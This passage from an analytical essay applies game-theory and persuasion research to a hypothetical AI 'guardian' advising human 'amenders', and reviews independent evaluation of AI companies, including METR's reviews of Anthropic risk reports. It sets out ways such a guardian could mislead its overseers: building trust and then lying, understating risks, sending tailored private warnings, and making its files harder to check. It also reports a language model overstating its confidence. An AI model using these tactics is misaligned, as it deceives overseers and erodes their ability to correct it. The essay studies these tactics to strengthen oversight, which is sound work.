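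| Votes needed to adopt | Guardian wants rejection, p = 0.04: every member | Guardian wants adoption, p = 0.40: cautious member | Middle member | Tolerant member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.60 | −0.67 | 0 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.87 | −4.29 | −1.71 | 0 |

When the guardian wants adoption, even the tolerant member does best if all three must agree. Even the cautious member does best by leaving the decision to the tolerant one when the guardian wants rejection, because the tolerant member is the hardest to frighten. Under unanimity, the middle and tolerant members each gain 0.20, compared with 0.60 and 0.87 without a guardian.

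Letting one member change the rules would still be rash. The gain of 0.87 depends on the guardian warning about every dangerous proposal. At p = 0.20, if the guardian stayed silent, the tolerant member would adopt everything and the cautious member would lose an average of 3 per proposal. If the amenders had misjudged what the guardian wanted, their result would be the one in the bottom right of the table.

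Alonso and Câmara suggest setting different voting rules for different recurring issues when voters know which way the persuader leans. Voters might do even better by promising to reject anything that arrives without full evidence, but a majority shown strong but incomplete evidence would be tempted to break that promise. A voting rule is easier to enforce because anyone can count votes, while the minority would struggle to prove in court that the evidence had been insufficient.

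### Members who look after different things

Bardhi and Guo's *Modes of persuasion toward unanimous consent* (2018) studies a sender who needs every member's approval for a project. Each member cares about a different aspect of it, as separate regulators might. If the aspects are all good or all bad together, the sender only has to persuade the strictest member. That member gains nothing, but the more lenient members gain because the sender has to meet her standard. The same happens in the top row of the table when the guardian wants adoption.

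If the aspects are only partly related, the result depends on what each member's evidence may cover. If it can cover every aspect, the sender again leaves the strictest member, and perhaps a few others, with no gain. If it can cover only the member's own aspect, the sender may benefit from telling the strictest member the whole truth.

In one example, three members would lose 41, 40 and 39 from the project if their own aspects of it were bad, and each would gain 1 if hers was good. The sender's best method always tells the strictest member when her aspect is bad. It recommends approval to the other two in 61% and 64% of the cases where theirs are bad. They follow the recommendation because the aspects tend to be good or bad together, so the strictest member's approval is reassuring. Bardhi and Guo call members like her "information guards". If a council divided its work by subject, its strictest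 member could get accurate information this way, even from a guardian biased toward adoption.

A guardian that wants rejection is in a much easier position when adoption requires unanimity, since one frightened member is enough.

### Telling each member something different

Private reports make this easier still. In *Private Bayesian persuasion*, Arieli and Babichenko (2019) studied a sender who messages many people separately before each decides whether to adopt a product. The sender can win people over on the same occasions, which is best if it needs all of them at once, or on different occasions, which is best if it needs only one each time.

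Suppose p = 0.04 and all three members must approve a proposal for it to pass. Of 1,000 proposals, the guardian warns all three members about the 40 dangerous ones and only one member about each of the 960 safe ones: the cautious member about 600, the middle member about 300 and the tolerant member about 60. After a warning, the probability of danger is 6.25% for the cautious member, 11.8% for the middle member and 40% for the tolerant member. Each figure exceeds that member's threshold, so every proposal gets at least one vote against it and fails. With public reports, the guardian could block only 80% of proposals.

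Kerman and Tenev (2024), in *Information design for weighted voting*, proved that when voters take their messages at face value, private messages give a sender seeking approval no advantage over public ones if and only if some voter has a veto. In their application to the UN Security Council, a lobbyist gains nothing by approaching members privately on substantive matters, where the permanent members have vetoes, but may gain on procedural matters, where nobody does. For a guardian that wants a proposal rejected, the equivalent of a veto player is a member who can adopt the proposal alone.

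Under the scheme with the 960 safe proposals, a shrewd member could work out that she should ignore a warning. Her vote against adoption changes the outcome only if the other two vote in favour, and they do so only when the proposal is safe. *Persuading Strategic Voters* finds the same weakness more generally. When a sender chooses the private messages that work best on people who take them at face value and vote accordingly, it is in nobody's interest to vote that way.

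But a guardian can exploit shrewd voters too. Bardhi and Guo proved that a sender who can base private recommendations on all the facts gets approval almost every time, unless approval needs every vote. A guardian that wants rejection can use the same method. It could advise all three members to reject in 998 of 1,000 cases, only one of them to reject in one dangerous case, and none of them to reject in one safe case. A member advised to reject knows that her vote can be decisive only in the dangerous case, so she votes to reject every time.

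This result looks fragile. A member who took the advice at face value would put the danger at about 4% and vote to adopt. *Pivotal Persuasion* (Chan, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) also found that the sender is no longer certain to succeed when voters personally lose something by voting for the sender's choice, provided that no voter, deciding alone, would choose it without persuasion. Private communication still raised the sender's chances.

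The estimated advantage is smaller in an earlier model. *Discriminatory Persuasion* (Chan, Li and Wang, 2015) assumes that convincing more voters takes stronger evidence, which rules out the trick above. At p = 0.40, with two votes needed, its formula implies that the guardian wins 68.75% of proposals with private reports, compared with 66.7% with public ones. A public report just strong enough to convince the middle member is stronger than the tolerant member requires. Private reports let the guardian use some of that surplus to win over the cautious member, by varying which two members it reassures. In about 21 cases per 1,000, all of them dangerous, it reassures the cautious and tolerant members but not the middle one, and neither knows who else was reassured.

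### What members gain by comparing notes

If those two members asked the middle one what the guardian had said, they would realise the proposal was dangerous. Sharing what the guardian told each member would also expose the scheme with the 960 safe proposals, since a single warning means the proposal is safe and three mean it is dangerous.

If the guardian expected the members to talk to each other, it would choose a different method that kept them from learning everything. Chan, Li and Wang point out that private persuasion works no better than public persuasion when voters freely share what they heard. The guardian could then block 80% of proposals instead of all of them, and each member's average gain would rise from 0 to 0.20.

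However, members may not share their information honestly. Bardhi and Guo note that full sharing can fail when voters would still disagree after hearing everything. At a 7% probability of danger, for example, the cautious member would want to reject the change and the other two would want to adopt it, so she might exaggerate her warning.

Sharing within small groups may not help either. *Persuasion Gains and Losses from Peer Communication* (Kerman, Tenev and Zabarnyi, 2025) describes a company that needs five of nine potential clients to adopt its software. The clients think the software has a one-in-three chance of being good, and they will adopt it if they come to think the chance is at least one in two.

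| Who shares messages | Company's chance of success |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 93% |
| Four separate pairs | 89% |
| Each client with two neighbours in a circle | 93% |
| Everyone | 67% |

The circle has more than twice as many links as the four pairs, yet the company does as well as it would if nobody talked, because it knows exactly who talks to whom and designs its messages accordingly. A guardian that had watched the same council for decades might also know who talks to whom.

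Leaks that the sender cannot predict are harder to design around. *Leakage-Robust Bayesian Persuasion* (Haghtalab, Qiao and Yang, 2024) requires a sender's messages to work whichever ones leak, as long as each person sees no more than a fixed number of other people's messages. In some cases, a number of leaks proportional to the logarithm of the group's size is enough to leave the sender no better off than if it had sent its messages publicly. In a large assembly, a few members who might show their reports to anyone could therefore protect the rest.

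## What the amenders can learn from the guardian's record

Amenders who cannot check an individual report, even by comparing notes, might still judge the guardian by its past advice. A guardian that serves for centuries will comment on thousands of proposals, and it should lose the amenders' trust if its advice is repeatedly bad. The prospect of losing trust disciplines the guardian only if the amenders can discover its bad advice and safely stop listening to it.

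### Building credibility and spending it

In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) studied people who must decide whether to trust someone whose motives are uncertain. An adviser becomes credible by repeatedly being accurate and useful, which can sustain a long relationship without a binding contract. But Sobel also described situations in which the adviser gains by exploiting that reputation.

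Suppose the amenders will consider ten ordinary proposals and then a very important one. A hostile guardian would gain 1 from getting a dangerous ordinary proposal adopted and 50 from getting a dangerous important one adopted. Either way, the accident would expose it and nobody would listen to it again. It therefore gives honest advice ten times and lies the eleventh time. The amenders do get ten honest answers, but a sincere guardian would have given the same ones, so they don't help the amenders tell the two apart. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024), who studied how to manage sources of secret intelligence, note that in models like this an adviser typically builds trust early and exploits it later.

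Exposure takes longer when forecasts are uncertain. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extends Sobel's model to advisers with imperfect information, and shows that an opportunist can manipulate prices repeatedly without ever being fully found out. Suppose the guardian gives certain proposals a 5% chance of causing an accident when the real chance is 15%, and the amenders initially think there is a 5% chance that it is understating risks in this way. One accident triples the odds that it is, which raises their suspicion to about 14%. Ten safe adoptions then bring it back to 5%. If the guardian understated every risk, their suspicion would take roughly forty adoptions to reach 50%, and the guardian could delay this by mixing in honest figures. If the accidents involved engineered pathogens, the amenders might not survive enough of them to detect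 the understatement.

Starting with small decisions would not remove the temptation. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) examines how to spread the stakes of a relationship over time when one side may be secretly biased. In its model the hidden bias is the decision-maker's, but a biased adviser would face a similar choice between gaining now and being trusted later. If the possible bias is large, the stakes should start small and grow, because the biased side behaves well only while the decisions still to come matter more than the current one. In one example, each of ten decisions matters four times as much as the one before, so the last carries about three-quarters of the total weight, and by then the biased side has no later decisions to give it a reason to behave well.

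### Punishing a guardian that nobody can replace

So far, the amenders have ignored a guardian they caught lying. Kivinen and Kuzmics (2025), in *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk*, doubt that a decision-maker with only one expert would do this. They give the example of an elected politician and a long-serving official, as in the television comedy *Yes Minister*. The politician can't fire the official and doesn't want to, since nobody else has the information. If the politician catches the official in a lie and stops listening, both suffer, so both have reason to reconcile. An official who foresees this has less reason to fear being caught.

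Kivinen and Kuzmics proved that if the two sides can always renegotiate like this, the decision-maker cannot get close to the result a firm threat would secure. They are left with a compromise in which the expert tells the truth and the decision-maker doesn't fully exploit it. In a yes-or-no decision like the prosecutor's, the decision-maker sometimes does what the expert wants even though the expert's honest report points the other way. For the amenders, this would mean knowingly rejecting some safe proposals to keep the guardian candid. In a decision of degree, as in Crawford and Sobel's problem, a more biased expert leaves the decision-maker worse off.

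### A well-meaning guardian with a reputation to protect

A guardian that wants exactly what the amenders want can still distort its advice out of concern for its reputation. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, showed this for an adviser who twice advises a decision-maker who suspects the adviser of a particular bias.

Suppose a technology is equally likely to be dangerous or safe, and the guardian's evidence is right three-quarters of the time. The amenders match the strictness of the limit to how likely they think danger is. They think the guardian is equally likely to share their aims or to always want the strictest possible limit. After each decision, they learn whether the technology was dangerous.

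If a sincere guardian always reports its evidence, a biased one that cares equally about both decisions will warn every time. The amenders' trust then changes as follows.

| Guardian's advice | What the amenders learn later | Probability that the guardian is sincere |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 50% |
| Warns | Dangerous | 43% |
| Warns | Safe | 20% |
| Reassures | Either | 100% |

Even a correct warning lowers the amenders' trust in the guardian, because a biased guardian gives correct warnings more often than a sincere one. So a sincere guardian with evidence of danger has to choose between a better limit now and more influence later. In this example, it stops being reliably truthful when the later decision matters more than about twelve times as much as the current one. A permanent guardian could face that choice with every minor proposal. Since the amenders suspect it of excessive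 caution, it would give more reassuring advice than its evidence supports.

The amenders would allow for this, so their limits would still be right on average but less accurate. Morris proved that if the later decision matters enough, the adviser conveys no information in the earlier one. Reputation also has benefits, because a biased adviser may moderate its advice to look sincere, and the decision-maker may learn which kind of adviser it is. These benefits may or may not outweigh the harm.

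Morris also found that concern for reputation can encourage an adviser to tell the truth if its information is perfect or if it can later prove what its evidence was. The adviser is also more likely to distinguish itself from a biased one if it values truthfulness for its own sake. Developers might try to build such a guardian, but the amenders would still have to judge whether they had succeeded.

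### Warnings that nobody tests

Morris, like Kivinen and Kuzmics, assumed that the decision-maker always learns the truth afterwards, but the amenders would not always learn it. An accident may reveal the guardian's mistake if they adopt a proposal it wrongly called safe. But if they reject a proposal because the guardian wrongly called it dangerous, nobody tries it, so no outcome reveals the mistake.

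Researchers who evaluate algorithms call this the selective labels problem. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) discusses judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial. A court finds out whether a defendant would have fled only if the judge released them. The paper's solution relies on some judges being more lenient than others. It starts with the defendants whom the most lenient judges released, since those defendants' outcomes are known, and lets an algorithm choose which of them to detain until its release rate matches a stricter judge's. Researchers can then compare the algorithm's failures with the stricter judge's. This works only if lenient and strict judges receive similar cases. Amenders could do something similar if another country had lifted the same ban, but under Bostrom's singleton they would have no other country to look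 at.

The next table gives the average results for 100 proposals in the running example, assuming the amenders always follow the guardian's advice and every dangerous proposal they adopt leads to a visible accident.

| Prior p | Guardian's method | Warnings | Adopted | Accidents | Safe proposals rejected (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Warns only about dangerous proposals | 5 | 95 | 0 | 0 |
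| 0.05 | Blocks as many as it can | 50 | 50 | 0 | 45 |
| 0.05 | Warns about half at random | 50 | 50 | 2.5 | 47.5 |
| 0.30 | Gets as many adopted as it can | 22 | 78 | 8 | 0 |
| 0.30 | Reassures every time | 0 | 100 | 30 | 0 |

An auditor would find no accidents in either of the top two rows, although one guardian caused the amenders to reject 45 safe proposals. The auditor could probably rule out the random method, which would produce 50 adoptions without an accident only 8% of the time. A guardian that steers towards rejection would therefore gain a deserved reputation for knowing what is dangerous.

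The amenders can see only one difference between the top two rows, which is the number of warnings. If they are sure that only 5% of proposals are dangerous, they know that most of the 50 warnings were false. But if they are unsure, the guardian could suggest that proposals have become more dangerous. Fifty adoptions without an accident are just as likely if all 50 rejected proposals were dangerous as if only five were. A small increase in warnings would also be hard to notice, since a method that gives 50 warnings on average will give between 40 and 60 in about 95% of batches.

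False reassurance is much easier to detect. If p = 0.30 and a guardian told the amenders that every proposal had a 10% chance of danger, they would expect 10 accidents in 100 adoptions and see about 30.

This imbalance gives even an unbiased guardian a reason to warn too often. Suppose it shares the amenders' payoffs but also loses credibility, which it values at K, if an accident happens after it has reassured them. It loses no credibility when a proposal is rejected. If the probability of danger is q, adoption is worth 1 − 10q to the amenders but only 1 − (10 + K)q to the guardian, so the guardian's risk threshold is 1/(10 + K). With K = 10, it would warn against any proposal with more than a 5% chance of danger, whereas the amenders would accept anything below 10%. This effect is the opposite of the one Morris found. Which is stronger depends on whether the guardian has more to fear from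 causing an accident or from seeming biased.

*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) studies one-sided feedback with present-day AI systems in mind. An agent reports how confident it is about a task, and a user decides whether to delegate the task or do it herself. She sees how well the agent does only if she delegates. An agent that expects to fail can therefore keep the failure out of its record by reporting low confidence, but in equilibrium this happens only if the user thinks honest agents are a minority.

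The agent also earns a fee whenever the user delegates, so it has a reason to exaggerate. When Arghal and colleagues put a language model in this role, they told it which tasks it would probably fail, and it still claimed high confidence on 56% of them. They calculated that its reporting destroyed 68% of the gains from delegation. 71% of that loss was unrecoverable even for a sophisticated user, because the reports no longer carried the necessary information. The fee at least leads the agent to take on tasks where others can see it fail. A guardian that wants an amendment rejected has no such incentive, because nobody can test its advice if the amenders follow it.

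### Tests that an ignorant forecaster can pass

Even if the amenders could see how every proposal would have turned out, they would struggle to test one forecaster on its own. Foster and Vohra showed that a forecaster who knows nothing about the subject can pass a calibration test by choosing its forecasts partly at random. Over a long series it is almost certain to pass, as long as the outcomes don't depend on the random choice it has just made.

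Sandroni (2003), in *The Reproducible Properties of Correct Forecasts*, extended this from calibration to any test that ends after a fixed number of forecasts and uses only the forecasts and the outcomes. Suppose an expert who reports the true probabilities will pass such a test at least 95% of the time, whatever those probabilities are. Sandroni proved that someone who knows nothing can then also pass it at least 95% of the time, whatever the outcomes.

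The proof treats the test as a game between the forecaster and an opponent who picks the outcomes. If the forecaster knew the odds with which the opponent picked each series, it could report the matching probabilities and pass 95% of the time. By the minimax theorem, it therefore has a single randomized strategy that does as well without knowing the odds. *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) extended the result to tests with no fixed end, provided that any decision to fail a forecaster depends only on its forecasts and the outcomes up to that point.

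The weak point is the requirement that a true expert pass the test whatever the true probabilities are. Amenders who could rule out most possibilities beforehand could set a harder test, but they would need to know something about the subject to rule them out.

Comparing two forecasters avoids the problem. In *Comparative Testing of Experts* (2008), Al-Najjar and Weinstein assumed that at least one of two forecasters knows the true probabilities, and that both forecast the same events. Their test favours the forecaster that gave the higher probability to what happened. An ignorant forecaster is unlikely to win unless its forecasts are close to the truth in all but a limited number of periods. This is because the probability it gave to the observed series, divided by the probability the informed forecaster gave, is at most 1 on average. The chance that this ratio ever reaches 20 is therefore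 at most one in twenty, even if the ignorant forecaster randomises its forecasts.

In *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, Feinberg and Stewart (2008) proposed checking whether each forecaster is calibrated on the occasions when another makes a particular forecast. A forecaster who knows the true probabilities will pass whatever the others do. An ignorant forecaster tested alongside one who knows them will fail, except in a set of cases that is small in a technical sense.

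This test would also catch a guardian that gives vague warnings to hide what it knows. Suppose it gives each of 50 proposals a 10% chance of being dangerous, and five of them are, so it is perfectly calibrated. A second forecaster gives ten of them a 50% chance and the other 40 a 0% chance, and all five dangerous proposals are among the ten. The guardian gave the same 10% to a group in which half the proposals were dangerous and a group in which none were. However, the amenders would have rejected all 50, so they would have no outcomes to compare with the forecasts. They would also need a second forecaster that knew enough to divide the proposals this way.

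### How the amenders stop checking

The amenders could investigate proposals themselves, but the more they trust the guardian, the less reason they have to do so. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A principal with formal authority can always overrule her agent, but if she knows much less than he does and their aims are similar enough, she does better to approve whatever he recommends.

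In their model, the principal learns what each possible project is worth with probability E, at a cost of g_P(E), and the agent does so with probability e, at a cost of g_A(e). The principal's favourite project is worth B to her, and the agent's favourite is worth b to him. On average, she gets a fraction α of B from his favourite, and he gets a fraction β of b from hers. If she is informed, she chooses her favourite. If only he is informed, she approves his. Their average payoffs are

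u_P = EB + (1 − E)eαB − g_P(E) and u_A = Eβb + (1 − E)eb − g_A(e).

Each chooses the effort at which a little more would cost as much as it gained:

(1 − αe)B = g_P′(E) and (1 − E)b = g_A′(e).

The principal therefore investigates less when the agent is better informed (a higher e) or when she expects to like what he recommends (a higher α). Suppose the guardian always knows the answer (e = 1), B = 1, and investigating lowers the amenders' payoff by cE². They then investigate with probability E = (1 − α)/(2c). With c = 1, that is 25% if α is 0.5 and 5% if α is 0.9. In the second case, the guardian has real authority over 95% of decisions, although the amenders can still overrule it on any of them.

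This is sensible if the amenders are right about α, since their average payoff is then 0.90. If they believe α is 0.9 but it is really 0.5, they get only 0.52. If the difference consists of safe proposals they never adopted, they will not discover their mistake from the guardian's record.

Aghion and Tirole point out that an agent whose principal rarely interferes has more reason to investigate, because his recommendation is more likely to count. This matters less with a guardian that can investigate with almost no effort. An agent can also share information that makes the principal's own investigation easier, but they show that he gains from doing so only if β is greater than e. A guardian that nearly always knows the answer has an e close to 1, so it would rather not help the amenders check unless it likes their choices almost as much as its own.

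In the model, the cost of investigating, c, stays the same however rarely the principal investigates, but people tend to get worse at things they stop doing, which raises c. At α = 0.5, a fourfold rise in c would cut the amenders' chance of finding the answer themselves from 25% to about 6%, and they would then get even less practice.

Doctors may already be losing skills in this way. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced an AI system for spotting growths in the bowel. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the system was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after. The study was not randomised, so other changes at the centres may explain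 part of the fall.

People who learn with AI may also never acquire the skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned 52 software developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without an AI assistant. On a test afterwards, those who had used the assistant averaged 50%, and the others averaged 67%. New amenders who had always had the guardian's analysis would be in a similar position to the developers who used the assistant.

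The Polish researchers could measure the decline because the doctors still did some examinations without the AI and a laboratory can confirm the growths that doctors find. Amenders who never assessed a proposal without the guardian would have no comparable figures, and might not notice that they had lost the ability to check its advice.

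## Independent evaluators and their dependence on access

Amenders who can no longer check the guardian's advice themselves could turn to an independent evaluator, a body that examines the question for itself and has no stake in the answer. How much this helps depends on how often the evaluator finds the truth when the guardian's advice is misleading.

### What a second opinion is worth

At p = 0.05, 50 of every 1,000 proposals are dangerous. A guardian that wants rejection warns against all 50 and against 450 safe ones, and the amenders reject all 500. Suppose an evaluator examines every proposal and discovers whether it is dangerous with probability v, which is the same for safe and dangerous proposals. If the evaluator succeeds, the amenders act on its answer. If it fails, it tells them so, and they follow the guardian as before.

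The evaluator then cuts wrongful rejections of safe proposals from 450 to 450(1 − v) in every 1,000. Each safe proposal is worth 1, so the amenders' average gain rises from 0.50 to 0.50 + 0.45v. An evaluator that finds the truth 40% of the time would raise it to 0.68. If the guardian wants adoption at p = 0.30, the evaluator stops a share v of the 78 or so dangerous proposals that would have got through, and the average gain rises from 0 to 0.70v.

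The guardian cannot undo this by changing its method. Its advice makes no difference when the evaluator succeeds. When the evaluator fails, the amenders are in the same position as without one, so a 10% warning is still the weakest that works. Even a poor evaluator therefore helps the amenders, but making the guardian's own reports more credible did not change their average gain.

### When the amenders can pay for an answer

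Amenders who could choose when to investigate might do better still. Matysková and Montes (2023), in *Bayesian persuasion with costly information acquisition*, studied a receiver who can gather her own information after hearing from the sender. They found that the sender's best strategy is to reveal enough that she chooses not to gather any. The easier it is for her to gather information, the stronger her threat to do so, and the less the sender can influence her.

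Suppose the amenders can pay c to learn for certain whether a proposal is dangerous, on a scale where adopting a safe proposal is worth 1. If a warning leaves the probability of danger at q, rejecting the proposal gives them 0. Paying for the answer gives them 1 − q − c on average, because they can then adopt the proposal if it is safe. They will pay unless q is at least 1 − c. If c is 0.5, a warning has to mean at least a 50% chance of danger, instead of 10%, for them to reject the proposal without paying for the answer. The guardian can therefore raise at most 50 false alarms per 1,000 proposals, instead of 450. A guardian that wants a proposal adopted without that check also has to give stronger reassurances, which must lower the probability of danger to c/9 or less.

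| Price of a certain answer | Most the guardian can block, p = 0.05 | Amenders' average gain | Most it can get adopted, p = 0.30 | Amenders' average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 or more | 50% | 0.50 | 77.8% | 0 |
| 0.50 | 10% | 0.90 | 74.1% | 0.33 |
| 0.20 | 6.3% | 0.94 | 71.6% | 0.56 |
| 0.05 | 5.3% | 0.95 | 70.4% | 0.66 |

The amenders never pay for an investigation in any of these cases. At a price of 0.50, the possibility of an investigation alone gives them 0.90 at p = 0.05, while an evaluator that examined everything and succeeded half the time would give them 0.725.

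This depends heavily on investigations always finding the truth. Suppose an investigation lowers the amenders' payoff by 0.20 but finds the truth only 90% of the time. The guardian could still issue warnings strong enough to make the amenders give up investigating, but it would block more proposals by keeping its warnings at 10%, even though most of the false warnings would fail. The amenders would then carry out 500 investigations per 1,000 proposals, wrongly reject 45 safe proposals and gain about 0.81 on average, compared with 0.94 if investigations were always right.

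Matysková and Montes also found that cheaper information can hurt the receiver, because the sender may respond by revealing less. That doesn't happen in the table. But the price depends partly on the guardian, which may hold the data that an investigator would need. If the guardian could raise the price from 0.50 to 0.90 by making its files harder to use, it would block 50% of proposals instead of 10%.

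### Errors the evaluator shares with the guardian

An evaluator's overall accuracy can be a poor guide to v. An evaluator that copied the guardian's verdicts at p = 0.05 would judge 550 of every 1,000 proposals correctly, but the amenders would gain nothing from it. The relevant measure is an evaluator's accuracy on the 450 safe proposals that the guardian warned about.

Suppose the evaluator would find the truth 80% of the time with its own data, but in a share s of cases it must rely on the guardian's data or methods and so repeats the guardian's conclusion. Its effective v is then 0.80(1 − s). If s is one-half, the effective v falls to 0.40, and the amenders' average gain falls from 0.86 to 0.68.

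Hiring more evaluators helps only if they fail in different cases. If three evaluators each independently find the truth half the time, at least one would find it in 87.5% of cases, raising the average gain to 0.89. But if they fail because the guardian has withheld the same file from all of them, three do no better than one, and the average gain stays at 0.725. The amenders would see three evaluators reach the same conclusion in either case.

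AI companies' current evaluators may share some blind spots. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks companies to bring in several evaluation organisations and let them publish their disagreements. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) found that many of the forum's twelve members belong to one network, which grew largely on money from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement concerned with risks from AI. Some people have also held roles in more than one organisation. For example, a board member of one evaluator had been a founding adviser of another. None of this proves that the organisations make the same mistakes, but it would be unwise to combine their chances of success as if they were independent.

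### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Evaluators can also go wrong because they need to please the party they evaluate. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required certain industrial plants to have a private auditor measure their pollution each year, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

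The experiment covered 473 plants and lasted two years. For about half of the plants, the researchers and the state regulator assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Technical staff went back to a random sample of these plants to repeat the auditors' measurements. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, when 59% actually did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Auditors in the reformed system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. In response, the plants cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Because the researchers introduced the changes together, it is hard to say how much each one contributed.

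The auditors already knew how to measure pollution, so the reform worked by changing their incentives for reporting it. Amenders could copy most of the reform by choosing the evaluators and paying them from public funds. The repeat measurements would be harder to copy. In Gujarat, a second engineer could measure emissions from the same chimney, but someone rechecking an assessment of the guardian might need files that the guardian controls.

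Evaluators of AI companies have no system like Gujarat's. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation or what evaluators should be allowed to see. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. The open letter would bar payments that depend on an evaluator's findings, but that would not remove the pressure auditors faced under Gujarat's old system, where a plant could hire someone else the next year.

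### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its own models. These reviews are the closest existing counterpart to an evaluator checking a guardian, because Anthropic knows more than any outsider about the risks it is assessing and decides what the evaluator can see. Unlike a guardian, though, Anthropic is a company, and its competitors give it reasons for secrecy that a guardian might not have.

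Anthropic supplied both redacted and unredacted drafts for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), so METR could see what the public was missing. METR agreed that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low.

The next year's reviews were more critical. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. The model had reached the top of most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes what was wrong with it.

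The most important survey question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest probability employees could choose was "<50%", so someone who thought the chance was 1% would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was 45%. Such a survey would be of very little use to amenders with a risk threshold of 10%.

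The survey's wording also encouraged low answers. Anthropic told employees in the opening line that it would use the survey to rule a higher risk level in or out, and a heading above the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Five of the 16 employees initially chose an answer above the lowest option. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify their answers, but METR's account mentions no similar check on the employees who chose the lowest. METR had no reason to think the company had pressed the five hard, though it saw only summaries of the conversations.

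Anthropic then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR objected to counting a missing answer as a "no", but removed the objection from an updated version of its review because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it thought Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to establish this, and would probably have disagreed on that evidence alone. It relied instead on its own tests of the model and on months of public use that had produced no credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. Amenders considering whether to lift a ban would have no such record, because the ban would have prevented public use.

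The August 2026 report raised a different problem. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what Anthropic published with the private version METR saw. In public, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Privately, it gave a central estimate just below 2. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

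The public wording was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, but readers could have taken it to mean 1.3 or 1.97. The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling in the pace of progress as a threshold if AI is plausibly the cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, nearly four months after that date.

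Writing for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) cover another part of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe their review as relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. An evaluator who sees only the report can find faults in its argument but will struggle to notice evidence it leaves out.

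### A verdict without the evidence

METR had much more access for its next assessment, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment and spent over eleven weeks on the assessment, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on computing power, staffing and test scores.

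METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised it. The main public evidence is an index that combines many test scores. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

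METR states in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could publish its main conclusions freely and describe in general terms what was missing. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster.

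Redactions are not always this important. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and METR noted that, apart from exceptions it marked in the text, the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions.

An evaluator's verdict can help the amenders even when the evidence stays secret. Suppose that at p = 0.05 an evaluator can tell them only "safe" or "dangerous", and is right 60% of the time in either case. A 10% warning from the guardian would no longer be enough to block a proposal, because a verdict of "safe" would lower the probability of danger to about 7% and the amenders would adopt it. The guardian's best response is to strengthen its warnings to about 14%, so that the amenders reject the proposal whatever the verdict. It can then block only 35% of proposals, and the amenders' average gain rises from 0.50 to 0.65,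 even though the verdicts never change a decision.

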